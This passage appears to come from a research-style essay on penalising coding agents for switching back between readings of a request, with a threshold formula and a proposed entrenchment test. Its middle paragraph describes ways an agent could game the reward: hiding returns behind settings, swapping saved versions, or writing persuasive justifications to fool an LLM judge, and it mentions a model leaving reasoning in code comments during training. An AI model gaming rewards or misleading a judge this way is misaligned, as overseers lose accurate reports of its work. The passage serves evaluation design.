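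**The penalty for returns.** This term carries the greatest risk of entrenching a mistake. Suppose an agent has drifted from A to B for no good reason, rereads the request and now thinks that A is right with probability a. The penalty d works like the cost of rework in the earlier threshold for switching, so the agent should return only if:

a > (1 + d) / 2

The threshold is 0.55 with a penalty of 0.1 but rises to 0.75 with a penalty of 0.5, at which point the agent would often keep a reading that it believes is wrong. The penalty also applies only to the return, not to the drift that made the return necessary, so the run in the table that drifted from A to B and stayed there gets no penalty for switching. Penalising every unexplained switch would fix that, but it would still discourage the agent from correcting its own mistake.

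An agent could also hide its returns. It might build both programs behind a setting and choose one at the end, or switch back and forth between two saved versions. If a language model judged whether a return was justified, the agent could learn to write persuasive reasons for returns it would have made anyway. Rewards have already led to odd behaviour of this kind. During Composer 2's training, the model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and the team sometimes had to add new rewards to correct such habits.

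A version of the SteadyThought recovery test could check for entrenchment. Researchers would give the agent a project in which it had already implemented the wrong reading, add a document that settled which reading was right, and compare how often the agent switched before and after training. They would also need to run the test without the document, because an agent that had only learned to switch more often would do so there too.
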